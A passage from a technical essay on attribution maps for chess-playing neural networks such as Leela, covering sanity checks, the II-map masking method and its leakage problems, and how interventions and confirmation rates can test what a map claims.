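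The test also showed that when a method multiplies by the input, the picture remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. In a chess position with 20 pieces, gradient times input gives exactly zero on the same 44 empty squares for a trained network and a random one. Only the scores of the 20 pieces can differ, so a comparison over the whole board would find the two maps similar because of the empty squares alone.

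Later papers extended the original criticism and also found limits in the check itself. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that most methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules ignore the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the 2018 results came from the image tasks rather than the methods. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can score very well, and that randomising the upper layers leaves the strongest signals from the lower layers largely in place, so even a good map should change only to a degree. Failing the check is still a reason for doubt, but passing it doesn't make a map accurate, and the check is a poor way to rank methods.

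Nobody appears to have published the check of Adebayo and colleagues, which compares maps from a trained network with maps from a randomised one, for a chess network. The nearest thing is a control in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), where Jenner and colleagues compared Leela with a randomly initialised network. An unfinished blog post by the developer of lczerolens links that control to the check, but the control tested probes, small models that read future moves out of the network's internal values, rather than maps. The experiment would be easy to do, since the Leela project publishes many checkpoints from training. A researcher could compare maps from a strong network with maps from an early, weak version and a random one.

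### Newer tools and Leela's transformers

According to lczerolens' *Getting Started*, the package works with general attribution libraries such as tdhook and captum, so any of the methods above now takes a few lines of code. One of its tutorials, *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP*, comes close to comparing networks of different strength. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and gives each unit a share according to what it fed forward. The tutorial adds up the relevance of each piece type over 512 boards, subtracts the opponent's total from that of the side to move, and sets the pawn's value to 1.

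| Piece | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2.87 | 1.20 |
| Bishop | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| Rook | 4.45 | 1.77 |
| Queen | 6.68 | 1.65 |
| King | 0.12 | −0.04 |

The weaker network's relevance scores resemble the piece values taught to beginners, but the stronger network's scores rank a queen below a rook. A strong player who valued the pieces this way would soon lose, so the stronger network's scores probably don't measure how it values the pieces. Sixt and colleagues also found that LRP is among the methods that ignore a network's later layers, which is another reason for caution.

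These examples mostly use small convolutional networks, whereas Leela's current networks are transformers. Gradients can also be computed for a transformer's 112 input planes, but published examples are hard to find. For the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied, the lczerolens notebook shows attention weights, which determine how much each square draws on every other square when the network updates its values. The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, so it produces 360 grids of weights per position. The notebook displays the weights of one head for the knight on f3. According to the blog post, attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what it does with that information. They are also never negative, so they can't show whether a square counts for or against a move.

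Recent research on these transformers has turned to interventions inside the network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching on a version with about 109 million parameters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces parts of Leela with more interpretable components, then changes individual features to see which ones the decision depends on.

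Gradients could still reduce the computation these experiments need. Patching every square in each of 15 layers takes 960 runs of the network. Attribution patching estimates all 960 results from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying each gradient by the difference between the internal values in the two forward runs. Poupart compared several versions of this method with real patching on GPT-2, a language model, and found that only those closely related to the plain gradient were useful. The estimate is again linear, so a saturated internal value can distort it in the same way as a saturated piece. Its accuracy on Leela remains to be measured.

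## Masks trained to hide what a copy of Leela does not need

Hammersborg and Strümke distrusted their GradCAM maps of Leela, so they developed the information importance map (II-map). It hides pieces from a network while the network learns to choose moves, then shades the pieces that the network still receives. The network should therefore have been unable to use any unshaded piece. They released a preprint in September 2023 and a revised version in *Scientific Reports* in August 2024. In both abstracts, they describe the method as "guaranteed to highlight exhaustively and exclusively the information used by the explained model". The guarantee concerns a copy of Leela that they trained for the purpose, and it has gaps even for that copy.

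### Training a masker and a copy together

The method uses two networks. The masker takes the whole position and determines which pieces to hide, and the copy has to choose a move from what remains. For each training position, the program does the following:

1. The masker computes a probability, P, for each of the 768 entries in the twelve piece planes.
2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry. If the number is below P, the entry keeps its value. Otherwise the program sets it to 0. A rook with a P of 0.7 therefore reaches the copy in seven draws out of ten.
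3. The copy computes a policy from the masked planes and a few others, such as the one for whose turn it is, which the program never masks.
4. The program compares this policy with the one that the original Leela network gives for the complete position. It then adjusts both networks to bring the policies closer together and to lower the sum of the probabilities.

Written as a formula, training minimises

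$$D\big(p_{\text{Leela}}(s),\,M(R(s))\big)+\lambda\sum_i P_i(s),$$

where s is the position, R(s) its masked version, M the copy, D the difference between the two policies, and λ the price of showing one piece. Suppose λ is 0.05. If hiding a knight raises D by 0.30, training favours showing the knight. If hiding a pawn raises D by only 0.02, training favours hiding the pawn, although the copy's policy gets slightly worse.

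Raising P from 0.70 to 0.71 almost always leaves the result of the random draw unchanged, so the slope that training would normally follow is zero. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore use the straight-through estimator, which still makes the draw but computes approximate slopes, as if the program had multiplied the entry by P. They report in their preprint that many combinations of copy and masker were very unstable during training, and they blame mainly the binary draws. A smaller masker and a lower learning rate helped.

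They trained a copy because the masker and the network that chooses the moves have to learn together, and training a network of Leela's size from scratch takes a lot of resources. They cite an estimate that a network needs about 12 million human games to learn to play acceptably. A recorded game supplies only one move per position, whereas Leela's policy gives a probability for every legal move, so they assumed that a copy could learn from fewer games. According to the published version, the copy went once through 2,051,512 games. The project's code repository, patrik-ha's *II-map*, describes them as elite-level games from October and November 2021.

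### Reading the map

The masker produces twelve probabilities per square, and the map shows one of them. On an occupied square, it shows the probability for the piece there, and on an empty square, the highest of the twelve.

Boards without kings appeared throughout the copy's training, so the map can score kings, which SARFA and Shapley maps have to leave out. For the same reason, pinned pieces and the piece that makes the move need no special rules. Each map takes little compute because it needs only one run of the masker. The repository links to a web page where anyone can enter a position and see its map.

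Shading on empty squares is not informative. All twelve entries there are already 0, so setting them to 0 doesn't change the copy's input. A higher P there can't improve the copy's policy, and the penalty always pushes P down. Any shading left on an empty h7 comes from imperfect training and doesn't show that the copy uses the square.

Each map also covers all candidate moves at once. If Leela's policy gives a knight move 50%, a rook move 30% and a queen move 20%, the copy needs all three pieces to reproduce these probabilities, and the map will shade all three whichever move Leela plays. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that squares tied to one candidate move may obscure those tied to another, and leave maps for single moves to future work.

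### What the guarantee covers

When the program sets a piece's entry to 0, the copy cannot read that piece from its square in that run. Deletion and gradient maps give no such guarantee, because the network they explain always has the whole board as its input. But the map shows probabilities, not the result of one draw. If ten pieces have a P of 0.1 each, at least one of them reaches the copy in about 65% of draws. The copy therefore usually runs without a given faint piece, but training may have taught it to use that piece when it appears.

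"Exclusively" is also too strong. A piece with a P of 1 is available to the copy, but the copy might not use it. The penalty pushes the masker to hide useless pieces, but training is imprecise and may leave some visible.

The map also depends on λ, which the experimenter chooses. The pawn in the example, whose absence raises D by 0.02, is hidden when λ is 0.05 and shown when λ is 0.01, although Leela hasn't changed. A piece is therefore "not needed" if hiding it raises D by less than λ. Hammersborg and Strümke note that a heavier penalty usually makes the copy less accurate, and they say that the range of workable penalties remains to be seen.

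Some information reaches the copy without passing through the mask. The planes for the side to move and the fifty-move rule are always visible and never appear on the map. Castling rights could reveal more, since White's right to castle kingside implies a king on e1 and a rook on h1. The preprint lists the castling planes as unused, so they reveal no hidden pieces, but the copy cannot tell whether castling is legal. Earlier boards would reveal even more unless the mask also hid pieces on them. In the published version, Hammersborg and Strümke say they used models with only the current board where possible, but the reason they give is that a network with a history can return different outputs for the same position.

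The mask also can't hide empty squares. In the invented position where White sacrifices the queen on e8, the queen needs a clear path along the e-file. On the masked board, an empty square looks the same as a square whose piece the masker has hidden, so the copy can treat the file as open only if the masker reliably shows any piece that blocks it. The copy then depends on the file's empty squares, but the map can't show this.

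### A pawn that stands in for a king

The masker's input is the whole board, including the pieces it hides, so its choice of what to hide can give the copy information about those pieces. In an invented set of positions, White has a rook move that gives mate if Black's king is on g8, but a queen move is best if the king is on h7. The king is on g8 in 80% of the positions and on h7 in the rest. Black also has a pawn on a7 that affects neither move. The copy could find the right move every time under any of three masking rules.

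| Rule | Shown when the king is on g8 | Shown when the king is on h7 | Average number shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the king | King | King | 1.0 |
| Show the pawn only when the king is on g8 | Pawn | Nothing | 0.8 |
| Show the king only when it is not on g8 | Nothing | King | 0.2 |

The honest rule incurs the largest penalty. Under the pawn rule, the copy learns that a visible pawn means a king on g8, so the map of the mate shows a dark pawn on a7 and a pale king. The rule that hides the king on g8 incurs an even smaller penalty, because the king is most often on that square. Its map of the mate shades neither piece, although the rook move is mate only because of where the king stands.

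Hammersborg and Strümke found something very similar. In a mate-in-one puzzle, their map gave the king about to be mated relatively low importance. They suggest that this arrangement of rook and king is so common in high-level games that the copy could "assume" where the king was from the other pieces. In support, they show that the king's importance rose significantly in a variant with the king on a less usual square. They suspect the same cause in a position from the sixth game of the 2021 World Championship match, where the side to move is in check but the map does not highlight its king.

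If the copy inferred a hidden king's square from the visible pieces alone, it would sometimes be wrong. A masker can prevent these errors by showing the king whenever the inference would fail, so that a hidden king reliably means a king on its usual square. The moved king fits this rule well, but the evidence is one change of colour between two positions, which could also occur if the masker had learned only that kings on unusual squares are worth showing. In either case, the pale king doesn't show that its position is unimportant. If the program applied the first position's mask to the variant, the copy would receive the same input and return the same policy, whether or not the move was still mate.

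Near the end of both versions, Hammersborg and Strümke concede that rewarding the copy for using fewer pieces might be "more a obfuscation of information, rather than the removal of information". They add that any neural network probably learns representations that people find strange, and that the II-map at least makes them visible. This defence works for the copy but not for the original Leela, which nobody penalised for using many pieces. An encoding that the penalty encouraged in the copy is therefore no evidence about how Leela chooses its moves.

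### The same problem outside chess

Other researchers have studied this problem in methods that train a selector (here, the masker) together with a predictor (the copy). Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that if the inputs fully determine the answer and there are no more possible answers than inputs, the selector that scores best in such training shows at most one input. The selector works out the answer itself and signals it to the predictor by the location of that input.

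Jethani and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A method called L2X had to classify each digit from a single pixel, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. They then trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with half of the pixels hidden at random, so it could not learn the selector's code. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X was right only 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. For INVASE, another method of this kind, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

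A chess mask has enough room for such a code, since six pieces can be shown or hidden in 64 ways and most positions have fewer than 64 legal moves. The II-map probably isn't a pure code, because Hammersborg and Strümke judged that most of their puzzle maps capture what is needed for the solution, which a pure code would not need to do. Jethani and colleagues also found that imperfect training can keep a selector from reaching the encoding solution that their proofs describe.

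The king's paleness resembles a second problem that they identified, in which joint training favours hiding an input that matters only because it determines which other inputs matter. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, call such an input a switch feature. Their example is a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and on iced drinks in warm weather. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. They prove that joint training can hide a switch at least as often as its most common setting occurs. The king is on g8 in 80% of positions, so if it acts as a switch, joint training could hide it in at least that many.

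In their experiments, the switch had two equally common settings, so the predicted rate of marking it as important was 50%. INVASE marked it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all the important inputs. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only its mistakes about the switch, that rose to at least 99.8%, so this leak accounted for nearly all the important inputs it had missed.

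*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if it predicts the answer better than the values it shows would allow, and traces the extra predictive power to a conditional dependence. In the invented chess case, an observer who knew only that Black has a pawn on a7 would expect the king on g8 80% of the time. The copy picks the rook move with certainty when the pawn is visible, and the extra 20 percentage points come from the masker's selection of that pawn. Likewise, if the copy were much surer of the mate in the real puzzle than the visible pieces justify, the extra certainty would have to come from the mask.

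### Checks and repairs that would suit chess

EVAL-X could also test the II-map. An experimenter would train a second copy of Leela on boards with randomly hidden pieces, give it the boards that the masker produces, and measure how far its policy falls short of the first copy's. Hammersborg and Strümke report no such test. Passing it would not prove that the map shows why Leela chose a move. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an experiment on film reviews in which explanations of only ten tokens (words or parts of words), chosen using only word statistics and the predicted labels, scored 83.7% and passed the check. A chess masker could do the same by showing pieces that usually accompany a certain move, even if they are not the reason for it.

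Jethani and colleagues also used random hiding to fix the problem, in a method they call REAL-X. They train the predictor only on random masks, so the selector and the predictor can't develop a code together. REAL-X always picked out the switch, and on the digits its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. For chess, this would mean training the copy to choose moves on boards with any combination of pieces missing. With 20 pieces there are over a million combinations, so this would probably take many more games than Hammersborg and Strümke used.

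Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace hidden inputs with random values instead of zeros, so that a hidden input no longer looks different from a visible one. The median run of their method recognised the switch every time, and in over 99.4% of cases when the inputs were strongly correlated. They draw each replacement value independently, and they note that a predictor could in principle learn to spot combinations that never occur in real data. This is easy in chess, because filling each hidden square at random would produce many boards with two white kings or none, which the copy could learn to recognise as altered. The replacements would have to be plausible given the visible pieces, which requires a good model of what chess positions look like.

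*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) instead removes the cause of the leak by choosing inputs step by step, without access to the full set. A chess masker of this type would uncover one piece at a time and base each choice on the pieces already uncovered. It could not use the king's position on g8 as a reason to hide the king, because it would have access to that position only after uncovering the king.

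### How closely the copy matches Leela

Even a mask that accurately showed what the copy needs would explain only the copy, so the value of an II-map as an explanation of Leela depends on how well the copy imitates Leela. The preprint, the published article and the repository's description don't report how closely the two match. It would help to know how often the copy's preferred move is also Leela's, and how often this is true of a copy trained without a mask. The second figure would show how much accuracy is lost in copying, and the difference between the two would show how much is lost through masking.

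In one published puzzle, the solution is a bishop move, but the map gives the bishop very low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke see no way the copy could infer the bishop from the other pieces, and they conclude that the copy and the masker appear to miss the best move. If so, the map is accurate for the copy. Hammersborg and Strümke do not say whether the original Leela network finds the move. If it does, the map is wrong about Leela.

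The masker is likely to miss decisive pieces in tactical positions because it has to detect the tactic before the copy has computed anything. Hammersborg and Strümke also had to make it smaller to keep training stable. A larger masker would miss fewer of these pieces, but it would also be better able to work out the move itself and encode it in the mask.

A different copy might also give a different map. Hammersborg and Strümke say that a newly trained model would not be identical to theirs, though they expect it to be similar enough. That similarity is doubtful where two pieces do the same job. Suppose two bishops guard the same square and the copy needs to see only one of them. If it sees them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it sees at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This is 0.75 if both probabilities are 0.5, but 1 if one is 1 and the other is 0, for the same penalty. Training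 therefore tends to shade one bishop fully and leave the other blank, and chance may determine which. Nobody has published maps from several copies trained with different random starts, which would show how often this happens.

For the same reason, even if the copy always chose the same moves as Leela, that would not prove that they depend on the same pieces. The copy could match Leela's policy exactly using one bishop while Leela used both. To find out whether Leela uses the unshaded bishop, an experimenter has to change the input to Leela itself.

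## What changing a position can and cannot confirm

The obvious test of whether an engine relies on a piece, changing the piece and rerunning the engine, is circular when used to check a deletion map. SARFA computes a bishop's score from the engine's Q-values with the bishop on the board and without it. Removing the bishop again to check the map gives the same two sets of Q-values, so the result must agree with the score. Puri and colleagues avoided this problem in their robustness check only because they removed pieces that the experts or SARFA had left unmarked.

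The same circularity distorts comparisons between methods. If a benchmark ranks maps by how far the evaluation falls when their top-ranked pieces are deleted, a map made of deletion effects ranks first by construction. Gradient maps and II-maps are computed without deleting anything, so deletion does test them. Shapley maps fall in between, because they average many differences, one of which is the effect of deleting the piece from the actual board.

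A real test of a deletion map has to use a different change, a different outcome or a different level of the engine. In the made-up position with the queen sacrifice on e8, deleting the bishop on d3 proves that the mate fails without it, but not why. A different change is to keep the bishop and add a black pawn on f5, which blocks the diagonal and lets Black's king escape to h7. The mate fails even though White has lost no material, so the diagonal matters, not just the bishop's material value of three pawns.

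The experimenter can also test a map against an outcome other than the evaluation it explains. For example, they can compute the map from the network alone and check it against the move the full engine plays after its search, or against the results of games played from the altered position. The less the outcome depends on the engine's own evaluation, the better, because that evaluation can be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a position from a master-level game in which Leela recommended a rook move to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black 0%, because the move allowed a mating attack. A map of the first evaluation could pass every deletion test against that evaluation and still teach a player the reasons for a blunder.

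The third option is to change values inside the network, as activation patching does, which also makes it possible to test empty squares.

### What happened when researchers tested explanations of Atari maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked how often researchers test what they read into attribution maps of game-playing agents. Of the 90 papers they looked at, 11 used such maps as evidence, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers treated the shaded areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They included a further experiment for only three of the 46 claims.

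One of the three experiments only collected more maps from further runs of the game, while the other two changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so the experimenters put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before, which supports the explanation. Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what result would refute this.

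"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends writing each claim in a fixed form: these objects are shaded, therefore the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. The paper then tests three such claims by changing the state of the game rather than the pixels on the screen.

The first case concerned Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Maps often shade a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim the ball through it. If so, the shading should follow the gap when the whole brick pattern moves sideways, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original shading. This refutes the general explanation, but the map of the original frame may still have been accurate. An agent that reacts to gaps only on one side of the screen would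 produce these maps.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps shaded the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed under all four interventions, usually because it died early, while the shading on the score hardly differed from the original run. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlations between the change in shading and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, but their appendix shows three with p-values below 0.001. The size of the correlations matters more than their significance, and even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

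The maps therefore correctly marked the score as important, since changing it hurt the agent's performance, but they did not show which changes would do harm. Similarly, a map that shades a knight does not show whether the knight matters because of a square it guards, a line it blocks or its material value.

The third test examined the claim that the agent watches enemies that come close. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the blur-based maps gave this claim some support. They shaded nearer enemies slightly more, with correlations between distance and shading from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, no correlation was larger than 0.14 in either direction. A pattern seen across many maps can thus disappear under intervention. Atrey and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for establishing them.

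### Three kinds of change on a chessboard

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions by what they alter. A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under study, such as the gap in the bricks. A fat-hand intervention (the term comes from the study of causation) is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things.

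Chess engines don't receive pixels, but an experimenter can distort Leela's input somewhat as one would distort an image. They can blank the seven earlier boards while leaving the current one unchanged, or give a knight a fractional input value such as 0.5, as integrated gradients does. Any resulting change in output comes from how the network encodes positions, not from anything a player would recognise on the board.

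Deleting a piece is a "fat-handed" intervention, meaning that it changes more than the feature being tested. Removing a knight to see whether its guard of e4 matters also removes three pawns' worth of material, opens every line the knight was blocking, and changes which moves are legal. Suppose White is a knight ahead and the engine recommends trading queens, as is normal for the side with more material. If any white knight is removed, the trade may no longer be best, even if that knight had nothing to do with the queens.

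Other changes have narrower side effects, and an experimenter can choose among them according to the claim.

| Change | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the piece | All other pieces | Material, open lines, legal moves |
| Move it to another square | Material | Lines at both squares, new threats |
| Swap it for another type of piece | Which squares are occupied | Material, the squares it attacks |
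| Add a pawn that blocks its line | The piece and its square | Material by one pawn, other lines through that square |
| Reflect the board left to right | All chess relations, if nobody can castle | Every square's name, and so most of the engine's input |

Whether a change preserves the meaning depends on the claim. Moving the bishop from d3 to c2 preserves the meaning if the claim is that the bishop matters because it guards h7, but the same move is the decisive test if the claim is that the bishop matters because it stands on d3.

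A swap can have an unexpected effect even when the result seems obvious. Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish on the assumption that replacing a rook or bishop with a queen of the same colour can only help its owner. This assumption fails when Black's lone king is on a8 with Black to move, and White has a rook on b6 and a king far away. White is winning with the rook, but replacing it with a queen leaves Black with no legal move and not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

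Reflection preserves a position's meaning only if neither side still has the right to castle, because it moves the kings to the d-file, from which castling is illegal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used reflected positions to test language models, and in 349 of its 500 pairs the original position still allowed castling. Those pairs were only approximately equivalent, and the researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions differed by at most 80 centipawns. The colour swap, which flips the board top to bottom, exchanges White and Black, and gives the move to the other side, always preserves meaning.

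Reflecting the board left to right tests an attribution map without removing any pieces. If the map shades a knight on f3, the map of the reflected position should shade the same knight, now on c3, just as darkly. If it doesn't, the fault may be in the map or in the engine, so the experimenter also has to know how consistently the engine treats reflected positions.

Fluri and colleagues ran Leela with 400 search nodes (positions added to its tree) and expressed its evaluations on a scale from −1 to 1. Swapping the colours shifted the evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. This result is weaker than it looks because Leela's input always describes the board from the mover's side, so a colour-swapped position gives the network almost the same numbers. They also rotated and reflected 200,000 random positions without pawns, where these changes don't matter to the rules.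 The largest shift for a position exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and 0.5 in 0.09%.

Stockfish 15.1's evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 after a colour swap in 25.0% of positions, although the figures for the two engines are not directly comparable because Stockfish's scores reach the ends of the scale more easily. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues traced most such differences to the order in which Stockfish examines the legal moves, which affects the branches a shallow search cuts off. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave the side to move +0.66, but gave the equivalent side +2.17 in the colour-swapped copy. They also found that, for any given position, the difference disappears beyond a certain depth. Below that depth, an experimenter who deletes a piece and sees the evaluation change by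 a pawn and a half may be measuring only the effect of move order.

### Illegal and unfamiliar positions

Illegal positions can crash Stockfish, so programs that compute deletion maps skip or repair them. Leela's network maps numbers to numbers, so it still returns a policy and a value for an illegal position, even a board without kings. The experimenter cannot tell from the output that these figures are meaningless.

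A legal position can also cause trouble if it differs too much from the positions in training. Deleting White's queen from a balanced middlegame usually leaves a legal position, but strong engines rarely reach a full board where one side has lost its queen for nothing, so the network's output is an extrapolation. Atrey and colleagues make this objection to masking and blurring in Atari, where the altered screen may be one that the game could never produce. If the output changes a lot, the network may have relied on the queen, or the new position may be too unlike its training data for the output to be reliable.

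Hu and colleagues report an extreme case of the second explanation. They rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves their value unchanged, and asked six language models to evaluate each pair. Each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the models often called legal rotated positions illegal. Language models read a position as text and play far worse than engines, so these rates don't apply to engines. Still, the models' output changed greatly although nothing important on the board had changed.

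Engines fail in this way much less often, but Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating the board or swapping the two sides changed Leela's estimated winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. Their search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects positions, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

Search reduces the problem. One test compared the evaluation of a position with the evaluation after Leela's recommended move, which should be nearly the same. With a single node, where Leela relied on the network alone, the two differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, compared with 0.2% at 400 nodes. Maps computed from the network alone are therefore the most prone to this kind of error. Search doesn't remove it entirely after a piece is deleted, because every position further down the tree also lacks that piece.

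Two checks can distinguish an engine's reliance on a flagged piece from its reaction to an unfamiliar board. The first is to delete a comparable piece that the map left unshaded. If the resulting board is just as odd but the engine's move stays the same, oddness alone can't explain why deleting the flagged piece made a difference. The second is to search game databases for pairs of positions that differ by one piece. Both positions are then natural, though such pairs will be rare outside the opening and simple endgames.

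### Players do the same thing in their heads

A chess player might think these objections are overstated, since players learn to imagine a position with a piece removed. Spinnato cites training books by Mark Dvoretsky and Jesús de la Villa, and Capablanca's advice to simplify a position to bring out its structure. Even Hammersborg and Strümke, who distrust single-piece changes, accept that thinking about which pieces are needed helps players.

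Imagining a piece gone is useful for studying chess. A player who thinks, "If that knight weren't on f6, I could push my pawn to e4," learns that the knight is holding up the pawn and may look for a way to exchange the knight. The player ignores the other effects of removing it, which an engine cannot do. An engine given the board without the knight evaluates a position in which White is a piece ahead, and may well prefer an easy trade of queens to the pawn push. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the knight has no bearing on the push.

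The two questions also differ in subject. The player wants to know what is true of the position, while an attribution map is meant to show what produced the engine's move. A deep search by Stockfish answers the player's question quite well, whatever its network does. As with the experts' labels for SARFA's puzzles, the two answers nearly coincide in a forced tactic and can differ in quiet positions.

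### The confirmation rate

One positive example is weak evidence for a map, since it is easy to find a shaded piece whose removal changes the engine's move. A confirmation rate measures how often removing a shaded piece changes the move across many positions, compared with how often removing an unshaded piece does.

The count needs a threshold, because when two moves are almost equally good, the engine may switch between them for no reason worth explaining. Let â be the engine's move in the original position and s′ the altered position. The experimenter can measure how much the engine would lose in s′ by sticking with its old move:

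$$r=\max_a Q(s',a)-Q(s',\hat a)$$

A flagged piece counts as confirmed if r is at least τ, a margin that the experimenter fixes beforehand. If F is the set of flagged pieces and U the set of unflagged controls, the result to report is the difference between two shares:

$$C_F-C_U=\frac{\#\{i\in F: r_i\ge\tau\}}{|F|}-\frac{\#\{i\in U: r_i\ge\tau\}}{|U|}$$

Fluri and colleagues' results help in choosing the margin τ. In their test with recommended moves, searches of 400 nodes gave differences above 0.05 in 19.5% of positions, so a margin of 0.05 on Leela's scale would confirm many pieces by accident. A margin of 0.25 would be much safer. A fixed margin in centipawns means different things in different positions, because a change from 1,000 to 1,100 hardly matters while a change from 50 to 150 does. Martin and colleagues therefore count two evaluations x and y as different only if both their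 absolute difference and the ratio |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) are large. This ratio is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The absolute condition is needed because +5 and −5 have the largest possible ratio, 1, although both mean an even game.

The count has to leave out kings, the moving piece and any other piece whose removal makes the move illegal. Most maps shade the moving piece, and deleting it always rules out the original move, so including it would raise the rate for flagged pieces without giving any evidence about the other flagged pieces.

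The control pieces should match the flagged pieces in type and colour. Many maps tend to flag queens and rooks, and most of the unflagged pieces on a full board are pawns. Deleting a queen disrupts a position more than deleting a pawn, so a map that always flagged the heaviest pieces would easily outperform a random control. A side usually has only one queen, so the control for a flagged queen has to come from another position with a similar evaluation where the map doesn't flag the queen.

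Repeating the search on the unaltered position shows how often the move changes through noise alone. But with a fixed single-threaded setting, Stockfish gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't reveal the noise that remains. The colour-swapped copy of the Carlsen position would have exposed it. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of positions that Stockfish 18 rates as equal, uses another check. It searches each position to depths 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28 and accepts an evaluation as stable only if the last three agree within 50 centipawns. It includes both odd and even depths because engine scores can swing between them. An experimenter could likewise accept a changed move only if it is the same at the last three depths.

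Suppose a gradient map of Leela's network flags one piece in each of 100 positions, and deleting it changes the full engine's move by the required margin in 60 of them. The 60% figure alone overstates the support for the map, because deleting a matched piece that the map did not flag also changes the move in 45 of the 100 positions. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about +1 to +29 if the cases are independent. Roughly three quarters of the 60 changes would be expected from deleting any piece of that type. If the controls were random unflagged pieces, mostly pawns, the move might have changed in only 20 positions. The difference would then be 40 points, most of it due to the choice of control.

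If colour-swapped copies of the unaltered positions gave a different move in 10 of 100 cases, noise would account for some of the changes in both groups. Noise can't explain the difference between the groups, since it affects both equally, but it makes the difference look slightly smaller. Correcting for it would raise the difference to about 17 points.

The 45 changes among unflagged pieces mean either that the map misses many pieces that matter, or that deletion is too crude a test because removing almost any bishop or rook changes the move. Moving each piece to a square where it keeps its material value but loses its former role, then counting the changes again, could show which explanation is right.

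| Invented result | Flagged pieces | Matched unflagged pieces | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | +15 (+1 to +29) |
| Moved | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | +30 (+19 to +41) |

With these figures, the map looks better than it did in the deletion test, because most of the changes among unflagged pieces came from the loss of material. If moving the pieces had given 40 and 35, the map would have been hardly more informative than a random choice of bishops and rooks.

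If deleting a flagged piece barely changes the engine's output, the map may still be right, because the piece may be redundant, as when another piece guards the same square. The experimenter then has to delete both pieces and, as a control, delete matched pairs of unflagged pieces, because removing two pieces disturbs a position more than removing one.

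## What was measured when flagged pieces were removed

The published experiment that comes closest to measuring a confirmation rate used Breakthrough, a board game much simpler than chess. In *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022), Pálsson and Björnsson made seven kinds of attribution map for a neural network that plays the game. They removed the pieces that the maps ranked highest or lowest and let the program continue playing.

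Each side in Breakthrough starts with two rows of identical pieces. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to get a piece to the far side of the board or capture all the opponent's pieces wins, and there are no draws. Pálsson and Björnsson used a board of five columns and six rows, with ten pieces a side.

Their program is similar to AlphaZero but smaller. It combines a tree search with a convolutional network that outputs a policy and a value, and it learned from 630,000 games against itself. It beat every human who played it, including an expert-level chess player, but the researchers had no objective measure of its strength. The network takes only the current board as input, so they did not have to decide how to handle earlier positions, as an experimenter with Leela would.

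### Removing one piece and playing on

Pálsson and Björnsson took 10,000 positions from the program's own games, 10 to 30 half-moves after the start. Each map explained the network's value, which runs from −1 to 1. They had the program play both sides to the end after removing the highest-ranked piece of the player to move, after removing the lowest-ranked piece, and with nothing removed. They sorted the results into nine groups by the network's value before the removal.

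The table shows the win rate of the player to move in two of the nine groups. With nothing removed, that player won 51% of games in the level group, where the average value was 0.00, and 90% in the most favourable group, where it was 0.90. The last column is the win rate after removing the lowest-ranked piece minus the rate after removing the highest-ranked one, averaged over all nine groups.

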